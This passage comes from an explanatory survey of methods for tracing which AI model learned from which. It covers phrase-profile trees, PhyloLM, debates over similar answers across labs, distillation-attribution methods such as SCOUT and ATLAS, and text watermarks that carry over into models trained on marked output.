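The distance −ln S between A and B is then about 0.008, compared with about 1.86 between A and C and 1.59 between B and C. A tree-building program would join A and B first and attach C further away. A single very large ratio, like the one for "Elara", would dominate this calculation, so some methods record only whether a phrase is on a model's list of over-used phrases.

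Sam Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* builds trees from profiles of over-used words and phrases. It can group similar profiles step by step or use parsimony, a method from biology that looks for the tree with the fewest changes along its branches. In May 2025, *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* reported that Paech's comparisons of a new version of DeepSeek's R1 model suggested DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini for generating synthetic training text.

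A change between versions is better evidence than a resemblance alone. If R1 had always written like Gemini, the two labs might have had similar tastes, but a sudden shift suggests that DeepSeek changed something in its training. The change could have been a new teacher model, a public dataset that contained Gemini's answers, or a new way of rewarding good prose that happened to favour the same phrases. The profiles came from creative writing, so they are weak evidence of where DeepSeek got its training text for mathematics or code.

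Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed their method from genetics and compared how models continue the same fragments of text. They took 128 fragments from a collection of mathematical writing and had each model continue each one 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because two models may split the same word into different tokens. A fragment plays the part of a gene, and each continuation is one of the gene's variants. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's samples in which fragment g continues with a, the similarity of two models is

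S = Σ P₁(a|g)·P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²)

with each sum taken over all fragments and continuations. This is the same calculation as in the invented example, with shares of continuations in place of over-use ratios, and the distance is again −log S. A standard method called neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. At each step it joins two models that are close to each other relative to their distances from all the rest, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats.

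The team tested the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B whose developers had published their histories, and the structure of the tree matched those histories. When applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped them into their known families. It works less well on models available only as chatbots, because a chat interface adds hidden text around each fragment, so the models are no longer continuing the same text.

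*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) extends the classification task of Sun and colleagues to models that also handle other media, such as images. Models agree on many things because those things are true or obvious, which affects all these comparisons. *Machine individuality* (2026) addresses this problem. It had models rate words on qualities such as how strongly they relate to hearing or touch, and separated the ratings into a part that all models shared and a part specific to each model. The shared part was the largest, at 32.1 per cent of the variation. But a model's deviations on one quality predicted its deviations on others better than other models' deviations did. The study used ratings rather than prose, but a comparison of writing styles could also remove what all models share before looking for related models.

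*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested whether models that PhyloLM places close together also give the same wrong answers. Across 30 models, the correlation between distance and shared errors was 0.017, indistinguishable from zero, and only −0.086 on an adjusted measure. The study's own distance measure predicted shared errors better. The test used PhyloLM only in the chat setting, where it is weakest. Even so, a company choosing a second model as a safety check shouldn't rely on its distance from the first in a tree like PhyloLM's.

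### Which model came first?

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model learned from the other. A tree can't show this either until someone chooses its root, which requires information from outside the tree. When Yax and colleagues repeated their Mistral test with fragments of code, the program recovered the right structure but put the root in the wrong place. They therefore drew their other trees without roots.

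Biological trees usually compare living species whose common ancestors are extinct, but the ancestor of a group of language models is often still in use and included in the sample. Mistral 7B is the parent of several models in the study, yet the program places it at the tip of a branch as if it were their sibling. A tree also gives every model one line of descent, although a lab can train a model on text from five other models. The program will draw a tree for any set of models, even if none of them learned from another.

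Release dates can rule out some explanations for similar writing. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of their classifier's training and checked which of the remaining models the classifier mistook it for. When they included Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text, the classifier attributed 55.9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 76.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's to Phi-4. GPT-4o came out months before Phi-4, so it can't have learned from Phi-4's answers. DeepSeek-V3 came out only about two weeks after Phi-4, which left almost no time to collect Phi-4's answers and train on them. More plausibly, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3 both learned from text by GPT models, or from other text they had in common.

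The same test attributed most answers from Claude, Gemini and Grok to GPT-4o, including 82.8 per cent of Grok's. All three labs may have trained on some ChatGPT text, but the test can't establish that, because the classifier had to choose one of the models on its list. If GPT-4o writes in the most typical chatbot style, it will be the nearest match for almost any model not on the list. Methods designed to identify a teacher model have the same problem.

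### Why do different labs' models give similar answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did more than any other study to publicise the similarity between labs. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Each pair of different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases.

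Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a proper comparison. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which score only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study are hardly above this level, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are about 0.1 above it.

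Some of the effect survives. In the original study, different answers by the same model to one request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. But that comparison measures how much each model repeats itself, not how alike two labs' models are. There is also no human baseline. In the original data, 90.2 per cent of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, a comparison people have made since Heraclitus.

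Models can give answers that embeddings rate as very similar even though a classifier can tell the models apart 97 per cent of the time, because the two methods measure different things. Embeddings mainly capture what an answer is about. On different requests, two answers by the same model scored 0.111 and two by different models scored 0.109, so a model's style made almost no difference to the score. A classifier is trained to find small, consistent differences, so it can recognise two models by their wording even when both compare time to a river.

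Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes of the similarity. The experiments with ChatGPT dialogues show that copying can make two models write alike, but shared data can do so too. In PhyloLM's tree, the older model families OPT, Pythia and Falcon overlap, and Yax and colleagues point out that the developers of all three used a version of Common Crawl, the public web archive. The phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" sounds like ordinary advertising copy, which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o could both have learned from the web.

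Similar post-training is a third possibility. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research that traced the over-use of words like "delve" to training on human preferences, after finding that model architecture and training data didn't explain it. Raters at several companies may like the same polished words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found partly similar over-use across languages, and suggests that preferences learned mostly from English feedback spread to words with related meanings in other languages. However, post-training doesn't push every lab's model the same way, since GPT-4.1 uses em dashes and Llama doesn't.

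The available evidence doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes. Common phrases are the least helpful evidence, because all three causes could produce them. A mistake shared by different labs' models would be more informative. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) searched a large collection of generated poems for words that only one family of models used, and found "unrelentless", which is not a standard word, in 20 poems by Qwen models. If another lab's next model also began to write "unrelentless", training on Qwen's text would be a much better explanation than human raters' preferences.

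### When people start to write like models

These comparisons become harder as people pick up the models' habits, and some of the change in human text is undeclared model output. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) examined 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites, many of which had banned or restricted text from ChatGPT. Use of 56 words that models over-use rose about 14 per cent above its earlier trend, while none of 1,000 comparable lists of ordinary words rose more than about 7 per cent. The rise in the models' words was about 29 per cent on the third of sites where users edited answers least, and there was no rise on the third where they edited most. Liu can't tell whether people on the most edited sites used ChatGPT less or removed its vocabulary when they edited.

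The same uncertainty affects punctuation. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in em dashes in medical preprints and notes that most keyboards have no em dash key. The preprints' authors may have pasted in a model's text, or they may have come to like em dashes after reading so many.

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people adopt models' words, because the speakers aren't reading out a chatbot's answer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech that found a shift towards models' vocabulary. In *llm style slop is absolutely everywhere*, the writer admits to using phrases probably learned from models, but thinks model-written text explains most of the similar phrasing now online.

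This changes the over-use ratios even when the models stay the same. If people doubled their use of "delve into" from 10 to 20 times per million words, the invented Model A's ratio would fall from 30 to 15. Researchers can avoid this by using only human text from before ChatGPT's release, but they may then count new topics and ordinary changes in language as tics. Collecting new human text is also difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests themselves, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

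A classifier that compares models only with one another needs no human baseline, but it can still attribute a habit to the wrong source. The word "underscores" now appears in more than a fifth of MDPI's articles. A model trained on those articles could learn the word from human authors who had picked it up from ChatGPT. It would then resemble ChatGPT slightly more, even though it was never trained on ChatGPT's answers.

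## Can a model's outputs reveal which model taught it?

Behavioural attribution means inferring from a model's outputs which other model it learned from. The tester gives the same prompts to the student and to a candidate pool of possible teachers. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), Jang, Kim and colleagues define the task so that a method must then either name one candidate or abstain. The method should name the true teacher if it is in the pool and abstain otherwise. Abstaining means that the student's current outputs don't point clearly enough to any candidate, but the student may still have learned from one.

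Some methods need only text written by the student and the candidate teachers. Others also need the probabilities that the student assigns to text the tester supplies, which are usually available only if the developer has published the student's weights. Those probabilities are of little use unless the tester can compare them with those from a reference model, ideally the student as it was just before the suspected training.

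### Early scores for distillation

In an early study, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues gave models two scores for how much they seemed to have learned from other models, without trying to identify the teachers. For the identity score, the team asked models who had developed them, using jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training) that a program kept revising. The strict version of the score was the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

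For the similarity score, a language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. Average scores ranged from 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.17 for Qwen-Max. Another version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

Lee and colleagues give Phi-4 as a counterexample to the identity score. Microsoft openly trained this model on GPT-written data, but its score was not the highest. Most of its answers attributed it to Microsoft, or to Microsoft and OpenAI together, and the team infers that Microsoft had carefully prepared the data about the model's identity.

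The scores for base models are also misleading. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B had a strict identity score of 20.8 per cent, and the post-trained version had 0.1 per cent. The team concluded that base models show more distillation, but the post-trained version had learned from all the same text, because Alibaba made it by training the base version further. Post-training more likely lowered the score by teaching the model its name. The team suggests that the base model picked up GPT's name from public web text, which would be incidental exposure.

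The similarity score has a different weakness. It can be almost as high for another model that reasons at length as for the real teacher. On mathematics, a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview.

### Grammatical patterns

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's outputs. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, each time on the outputs of one of five open models: two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and following general instructions.

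Comparing the student's wording or meaning with each candidate's was hardly better than guessing at identifying the teacher. The team also measured how well each candidate could predict the student's text, expecting a teacher to predict its own student's writing well. But Gemma was much worse at predicting summaries by its own student than those by other students.

Grammatical patterns worked better. The team replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the final answer is" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each candidate teacher by which of the 50 most common four-label sequences in the candidates' texts it used. On the students' texts, the classifier identified the right teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

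On some tasks, identifying the teacher by grammar was little or no more accurate than identifying it by ordinary word sequences. Grammar was 13 points more accurate on one set of common-sense questions, but only three points more accurate on medical summaries and slightly less accurate on general instructions. The setting was also easy, since each student had learned one task from one teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of these accuracies "a bit unclear".

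### Comparing a student with its earlier self

A student should assign a higher probability to its teacher's text after training on it. But some models write text that is easy for any model to predict, so we also need the probability that the student assigned to each candidate teacher's text before training. The figures in this invented example are average log-probabilities per token, and those closer to zero mean that the text was more predictable to the student.

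| Text written by | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −0.90 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Candidate B | −1.40 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

B is the better candidate for the teacher because training raised the probability of its text more. B's gain of 0.40 means that its tokens became about 49 per cent more probable on average (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49), while A's gain of 0.10 means that its tokens became about 11 per cent more probable (e^0.10 ≈ 1.11). The raw score after training still favours A because the student already assigned A's text a higher probability before training.

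Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use the same calculation. For a candidate's answer y to a prompt x, the score is

f = −(ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y))

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, S is the student and R is the reference model. For candidate B this gives −(1.00 − 1.40) = 0.40. The method collects each candidate's answers to a set of public prompts, scores them, and names the candidate with the highest average. An alternative rule ranks each candidate's scores and names the candidate that wins most often at matching ranks. The reported accuracy is that of whichever rule did better, which is slightly generous.

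The team distilled three teachers into four small models and kept the 19 students that improved at mathematics. For each student, they tested four candidate teachers: the three actual teachers and a Gemma model that had taught none of the students. The test prompts were different from the training prompts.

| True teacher | Correct using the raw score | Correct using the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.6% | 100% |
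| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, so a result of zero means the raw score consistently ranked a wrong candidate first, as in the invented example. But the gain identified the right teacher after only 32 training examples in the three cases the team checked. It also worked when the training was in mathematics and the test prompts asked for code.

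The method also worked on real models. The team tested it on the six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and on s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's answers. From ten candidate teachers, including three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3, it identified R1 for all seven.

The method can succeed or fail depending on the reference model. One student began as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a post-trained model, and learned from GPT-OSS. The method always identified the teacher when the reference was that starting model or another post-trained Llama, but never when it was a base Llama. Presumably, the gain over a base model also includes everything the student learned in its ordinary post-training, which can outweigh what it learned from its teacher.

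### When no earlier version is available

Developers don't always publish the version of a model that came just before the suspected training, so SCOUT, the method of Jang and colleagues, works from text alone. Like Wadhwa and colleagues' method, it counts sequences of part-of-speech labels, here three to five labels long. These sequences reflect phrases and layouts that a model often repeats. On mathematics, Llama 3.3 writes headings such as "Step 1:", Qwen3 8B often writes "Let me", and GPT-OSS leaves out articles and subjects, as in "Need third".

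SCOUT averages each candidate's counts into a profile and drops the 15 per cent of sequences that differ least between candidates. It then measures the distance δ between the student's answer to each prompt and each candidate's profile, as 1 minus the cosine similarity described in the previous section. Since some candidates write in a style close to everyone's, the method also measures how far the other candidates are from each profile. The calibrated score for student S and candidate T over N prompts is

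Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

where μᵢ(T) is the other candidates' average distance from T's profile on prompt i, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances over all prompts.

Suppose a student is 0.30 from A and 0.40 from B, so distance alone would point to A as the teacher. If the other candidates are on average 0.30 from A and 0.55 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, then A's score is 0 and B's is −3, because the student is no closer to A than the other candidates are but is unusually close to B. SCOUT names the candidate with the lowest score if the gap to the runner-up exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

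This calibration only partly makes up for the missing reference model. It corrects for a candidate that resembles models in general, but not for a resemblance between this student and this candidate that existed before the training.

Jang and colleagues first tested SCOUT on small student models that had just learned from a known teacher. It correctly identified the teacher on two separate sets of prompts for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. They then tested twelve public models that developers had built by further training DeepSeek's R1-distilled models, mostly with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of the twelve each method attributed to R1 from a list of ten candidate teachers.

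| Method | Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | Maths (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gain, with the model before distillation as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Gain, with the distilled model as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking the language model Solar Pro 4 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows how a plausible but wrong reference model can mislead. A reference model that has already learned from R1 gives R1's text a high probability, so subtracting its score removes the effect the tester is looking for.

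On mathematics, a general-purpose language model did as well as SCOUT when asked which candidate the answers most resembled. SCOUT's advantage is in conversation, and it depends on the share of sequences the method drops. When it dropped 10 or 15 per cent, it attributed all twelve models to R1 on both sets of conversation prompts, OASST1 and Dolly. When it dropped none, it attributed one model to R1 on OASST1 and three on Dolly. At 25 per cent, it attributed one on OASST1 and all twelve on Dolly. Jang and colleagues used 15 per cent throughout and describe 10 to 15 per cent as a stable range, though that range is narrow.

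All twelve models also had the same teacher, R1, so a method that tended to attribute any student to R1 would get a perfect score. The team checked for this by testing the two models that DeepSeek had started from, and SCOUT didn't attribute either to R1. This is reassuring, but two models is a very small sample.

### Training a model to imitate each candidate

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which also needs only the student's text but uses token probabilities from a separate scoring model. The team used a Qwen model for scoring and trained three LoRA add-ons for it, one each for the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Each add-on makes the scoring model better at predicting text from its family.

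To attribute a text, the method calculates its average log-probability s_k with the add-on for family k, and s₀ with no add-on. The score is

z_k = (s_k − s₀ − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of s_k − s₀ on text by Mistral and Llama models, which belong to none of the three families. The method attributes the text to the family with the highest score.

This looks like Rawat and colleagues' calculation, but s₀ comes from the scoring model, not from the student before training. Subtracting it corrects for text that is easy to predict in general, but not for any similarity to Claude that the student already had.

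Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six public models with known teachers, two for each teacher family. For every model, ATLAS attributed most of the texts (63.3 to 93.6 per cent) to the right family. Random guessing would have a 1 in 729 chance of getting all six right. The two students of GPT started from different models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ATLAS attributed both to GPT, so it had detected something they learned from GPT's text, not just a trait of one starting model.

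ATLAS identifies a model's family but not its version, and it is less accurate on new versions. A separate test measured how often it could identify which of five families had written a text. Its accuracy was 99.7 per cent on text from the same versions and subject areas as its training data, 84.3 per cent on text from newer versions, and 74.3 per cent when the subject areas and instructions were also new. The classifier of Sun and colleagues, from the previous section, was 65.3 per cent accurate in the hardest case.

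The team then applied ATLAS to recent models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. It attributed 93.8 per cent of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, along with 85.2 per cent of those by Kimi K2.6 and 84.7 per cent of those by GLM 5.2. It attributed 90.6 per cent of texts by DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT. These shares are as high as those for the students with known teachers. Kimi K2.6 doesn't call itself Claude, so Moonshot may have corrected only the name the model gives itself.

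The team reports these figures as resemblance and doesn't claim that any distillation took place. The method could match models to only three families, and the team didn't check earlier versions of these models to see whether the resemblance was new. The method also attributed Grok 4.7 and four other models mainly to GPT, which may again be only because GPT is the closest of the three families to a typical chatbot.

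### A teacher outside the pool

Someone investigating a real model can't be sure that the list of candidate teachers includes the true one. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier always picks a candidate from the list, so it will pick the wrong model whenever the true teacher is missing.

Rawat and colleagues reduce this risk by naming a teacher only if the same candidate wins on two sets of prompts, beating the runner-up by more than a threshold each time. The threshold is difficult to set. The team chose it using students whose teachers were known. For new students of those same teachers, the threshold test was right 82.9 per cent of the time. For students of other teachers, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always answering "yes". When the true teacher was removed from the pool, the full procedure wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of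 19 cases.

The threshold doesn't transfer well between teachers because some leave much stronger signals than others. The full procedure detected all twelve students of the two reasoning models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which answers without long reasoning. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students would produce more false positives elsewhere.

SCOUT did better in its own tests. After the team removed the students' teachers, it produced no false accusations for the 19 mathematics students or the 19 conversation students. But zero errors in 19 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 per cent (0.85^19 ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the students came from only four starting models and three teachers.

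ATLAS leaves a text unattributed when no add-on predicts it better than the plain scoring model does. For two comparison models with no reported link to the three families, it left 68.2 and 74.6 per cent of texts unattributed and assigned the rest to one of those families. For the seven recent models in the main test, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it left at most 0.4 per cent unattributed. These seven may all have learned from the three families, but the comparison models were small and dated from 2024, so the result could also mean that newer assistants write more alike.

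### Several teachers and later training

The twelve models descended from R1's students suggest that a teacher's habits can survive a lot of later training. Jang and colleagues found the same when they followed 13 series of public models through successive stages of training. Every series moved closer to its known teacher when it was trained on the teacher's answers, and was still closer after later preference training and reinforcement learning than at the start.

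Further training on another teacher's answers, however, can hide the first teacher from SCOUT. Jang and colleagues took students of one model and trained them on 800 answers from a second. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 29 of 36 cases after 80 of these answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, they removed the second teacher from the pool, and by the end of training SCOUT identified the first in 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing. Rawat and colleagues' method, even with the original model as its reference, identified the second teacher in 14 of the 18.

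A lab could therefore hide one teacher by finishing with a modest amount of text from another, whether or not it meant to. It might do so with its own models' text, and a tester would then see mostly the lab's own style. Jang and colleagues point out that there is a limit no cleverer method can escape. For any test that uses only outputs to tell two equally likely training histories apart,

accuracy ≤ (1 + d) / 2

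where d, between 0 and 1, is the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories produce. If d is 0.2, no test can be right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the histories lead to identical outputs, the best possible test is a coin toss.

A student can also learn from several teachers. Dream-7B, a model that writes by repeatedly filling in masked words instead of going from left to right, learned from answers by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues measured a shift towards each, but they already knew which teachers to look for. None of these methods is designed to return a list of teachers, and a method that must name only one will miss at least one of the two.

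### Hidden, rewritten and incidental text

Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 as a teacher only when they had its full reasoning. With only R1's final answers, it didn't identify R1 for any of the seven students. This is a serious problem for tracing students of closed models that hide their full reasoning. The tester's disadvantage might be smaller in practice, because a rival that distilled such a model through its API would normally have seen the same limited text. The results for Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning, suggest that the method would then still rank the right teacher first, but by a small margin.

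A distiller can also change how the teacher writes. When the team had Llama 3.3 answer in a specialised format that altered its style, the method identified it as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers as examples raised the number to three.

SCOUT can still detect a teacher without the formatting. When Jang and colleagues stripped out headings and mathematical markup, all 19 students were still closer to their teachers than before the training. For Llama's students, this removed the symbols around "Step 1" but left the words.

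It is less clear whether a teacher can be traced after another model has paraphrased its text. Sun and colleagues' classifier still worked on paraphrased answers, but it had been trained on such text and was classifying the writers' own answers, not a student's. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would identify the original teacher, the model that rewrote its text, or neither. In the experiments on the transfer of names, students followed the model that actually wrote the text and not the one it imitated, which suggests that the rewriter might be easier to detect than the original teacher.

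None of these methods has been tested on incidental exposure, in which a little of a teacher's text is scattered through a huge pretraining corpus. The finding that 32 examples were enough doesn't apply here, because those examples were the student's entire training between the two versions. A suitable reference model can at least cancel out most of the effect of older web pages that both versions learned from. But if the lab has repeated pretraining with newer web text, any ChatGPT answers in that text will add to the gain, just as deliberately collected ones would.

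### When the candidates have learned from each other

To measure accuracy, researchers need students whose teachers they know for certain. This is easy when they do the distilling themselves, but leading labs' models may already have learned from one another before the experiment. Rawat and colleagues mostly chose teachers and students from different American companies, reasoning that legal restrictions limit distillation between them. They also included Qwen models and acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for those models.

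Related candidates make the teacher harder to identify, even when the history is known. Jang and colleagues tested seven of R1's students, each time adding the other six to the pool of candidate teachers. SCOUT named R1 for all seven students with the original pool, but for only one with the larger pool. The part-of-speech classifier and the two language models used as judges also dropped to one correct answer each. Rawat and colleagues' method, which uses an earlier version of the student, still named R1 for six. This result is the strongest argument for obtaining an earlier version whenever possible.

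In the experiments with 19 students, even the least significant result had a p-value of about 10⁻⁷¹. A p-value that small rules out a lucky choice of prompts, but not the possibility that the student learned from a model closely related to the named candidate.

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three models with disputed or undisclosed histories. R1 was clearly ahead of the other candidate teachers for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference. The dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. This suggests that Alibaba used R1's answers or text derived from them. For R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, but the reference was an older and much smaller DeepSeek model.

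The team used a second test for o1 and o3, which use unusual characters more often than other models. It scores o1 text both as written and with every character outside the basic English set replaced by a code. A model trained on o1's outputs should gain more on the original text. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 in four models that the team distilled from o1, and at most 0.037 in models not expected to have learned from o1. For R1 it was 0.937. That fits the suspicion that R1 learned from o1, but it is about 13 times the highest figure for the four distilled models, which suggests that something else contributed, perhaps the poor reference model. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which has an interest in whether R1 learned from o1.

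The third case was GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open model. It has no suitable earlier version, so the team used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead. The method ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest, which could mean that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on its rivals' text. But o1 is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS, and R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1 too, which could produce the same ranking. The test also puts o1 at a disadvantage against models whose reasoning is available, because OpenAI doesn't reveal o1's original reasoning.

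## Can a developer mark its outputs so that copying shows?

Behavioural attribution relies on habits that a teacher model happens to have, which other models may share. A developer can avoid this problem by giving its text a pattern that other models would produce only by chance. A watermark is a statistical pattern of this kind, and detecting it requires a secret key. Developers mainly use watermarks to recognise text their own models wrote, but a student model trained on marked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern.

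### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the previous token with the secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator assigns a share g of the vocabulary to a green list and the rest to a red list. The program then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ. The green list changes whenever the previous token does, so the scheme doesn't favour any one word throughout a text.

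With δ = 2, the odds of a green word increase by a factor of about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write "happy" (green) and "glad" (red), it now writes "happy" 88 per cent of the time. But if it gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9 per cent after "Barack", a red "Obama" stays above 99 per cent even when every alternative is green. The mark is therefore strong where the model has many good ways to continue and almost absent where it has only one, as in much computer code. This makes the mark less useful for catching distillation, because the campaigns Anthropic describes mainly collected outputs on coding, tool use and reasoning.

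To test a text, anyone with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. If G of T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of green tokens in unmarked text. Suppose g is 0.25 and 300 of 1,000 tokens are green. Chance would give about 250, so z = 50/√187.5 ≈ 3.65. About one in 7,600 unmarked passages would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, they detected 98.4 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens. The passages they missed were mostly predictable, such as text the model had memorised.

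Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes how the model draws a token instead of changing its scores. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a tournament. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidate tokens drawn from the model's ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens give every token a random 0 or 1 for each round. The candidates meet in pairs, and a 1 beats a 0. The winning tokens have more 1s than chance would produce, and a detector can measure this excess. According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that preserves text quality and another that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark.

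### From marked text to a marked student

Some older methods hide a signal in a model's weights. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that these methods assume the owner marked the suspect model itself. A teacher model's developer never handles the student's weights, so any signal has to reach the student through the training text.

Gu, Li and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that a developer can mark its outputs so that copying shows. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues then developed tests that work even when only a small part of the training text is marked. They call marked text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark made a quarter of the vocabulary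 green, and the previous two tokens set each green list. They mixed marked and unmarked examples in different proportions and trained a Llama 1 model on each mixture.

The ordinary detector works poorly on the student's answers because the green list after one pair of tokens is unrelated to the list after another, so the student can learn a preference only after pairs it saw in training. If testers have the student's weights, they can feed the teacher's marked text through the student and check whether its predicted next token at each position is green. This limits the test to pairs the student is likely to have seen. If testers can only ask the student questions, they prompt it with the teacher's instructions and count only tokens that follow pairs found in the teacher's marked text.

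The test is also stronger if the teacher's developer recorded the text that the student's lab collected. The table shows how much of the training text had to be marked for a clear result. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the student had never learned from marked text.

| Access to the student | Developer has a record of the text collected | Developer has no such record |
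|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked gives p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked gives p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | 1% marked gives p below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% marked gives p below 10⁻⁵ |

Sander and colleagues think the most realistic case is that the developer has no record of the lab's queries, since a lab can use other people's accounts. For a closed model, the test then takes something like 10,000 queries and works only if at least about a tenth of the fine-tuning text came from the teacher. A tenth is a large share for a lab that mixes text from many sources. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a little marked web text in a huge pretraining corpus would leave a trace.

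Unlike a high similarity score, a small p-value in this test helps rule out the possibility that two labs arrived at the same pattern independently. Two labs with similar raters may teach their models the same apology, but they won't both teach a preference for tokens chosen at random using one lab's secret key. The trace still doesn't show how the text reached the student model. The student may have learned the pattern from another model that had already picked up the mark.

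### The price of a weak trace

A student's excess of green tokens can be very small. Suppose that 26 per cent of its tokens are green, where chance would give 25. The number of tokens needed for an expected z of 4 is

T = 4² · 0.25 · 0.75 / 0.01² = 30,000

About half of such tests would still score below 4, because the count varies by chance. To pass the threshold about 98 per cent of the time, a tester would need an expected z of 6, which takes 67,500 tokens. Halving the student's excess over 25 per cent quadruples the number of tokens needed. If the student's share were 25.1 per cent, an expected z of 4 would take 3 million tokens.

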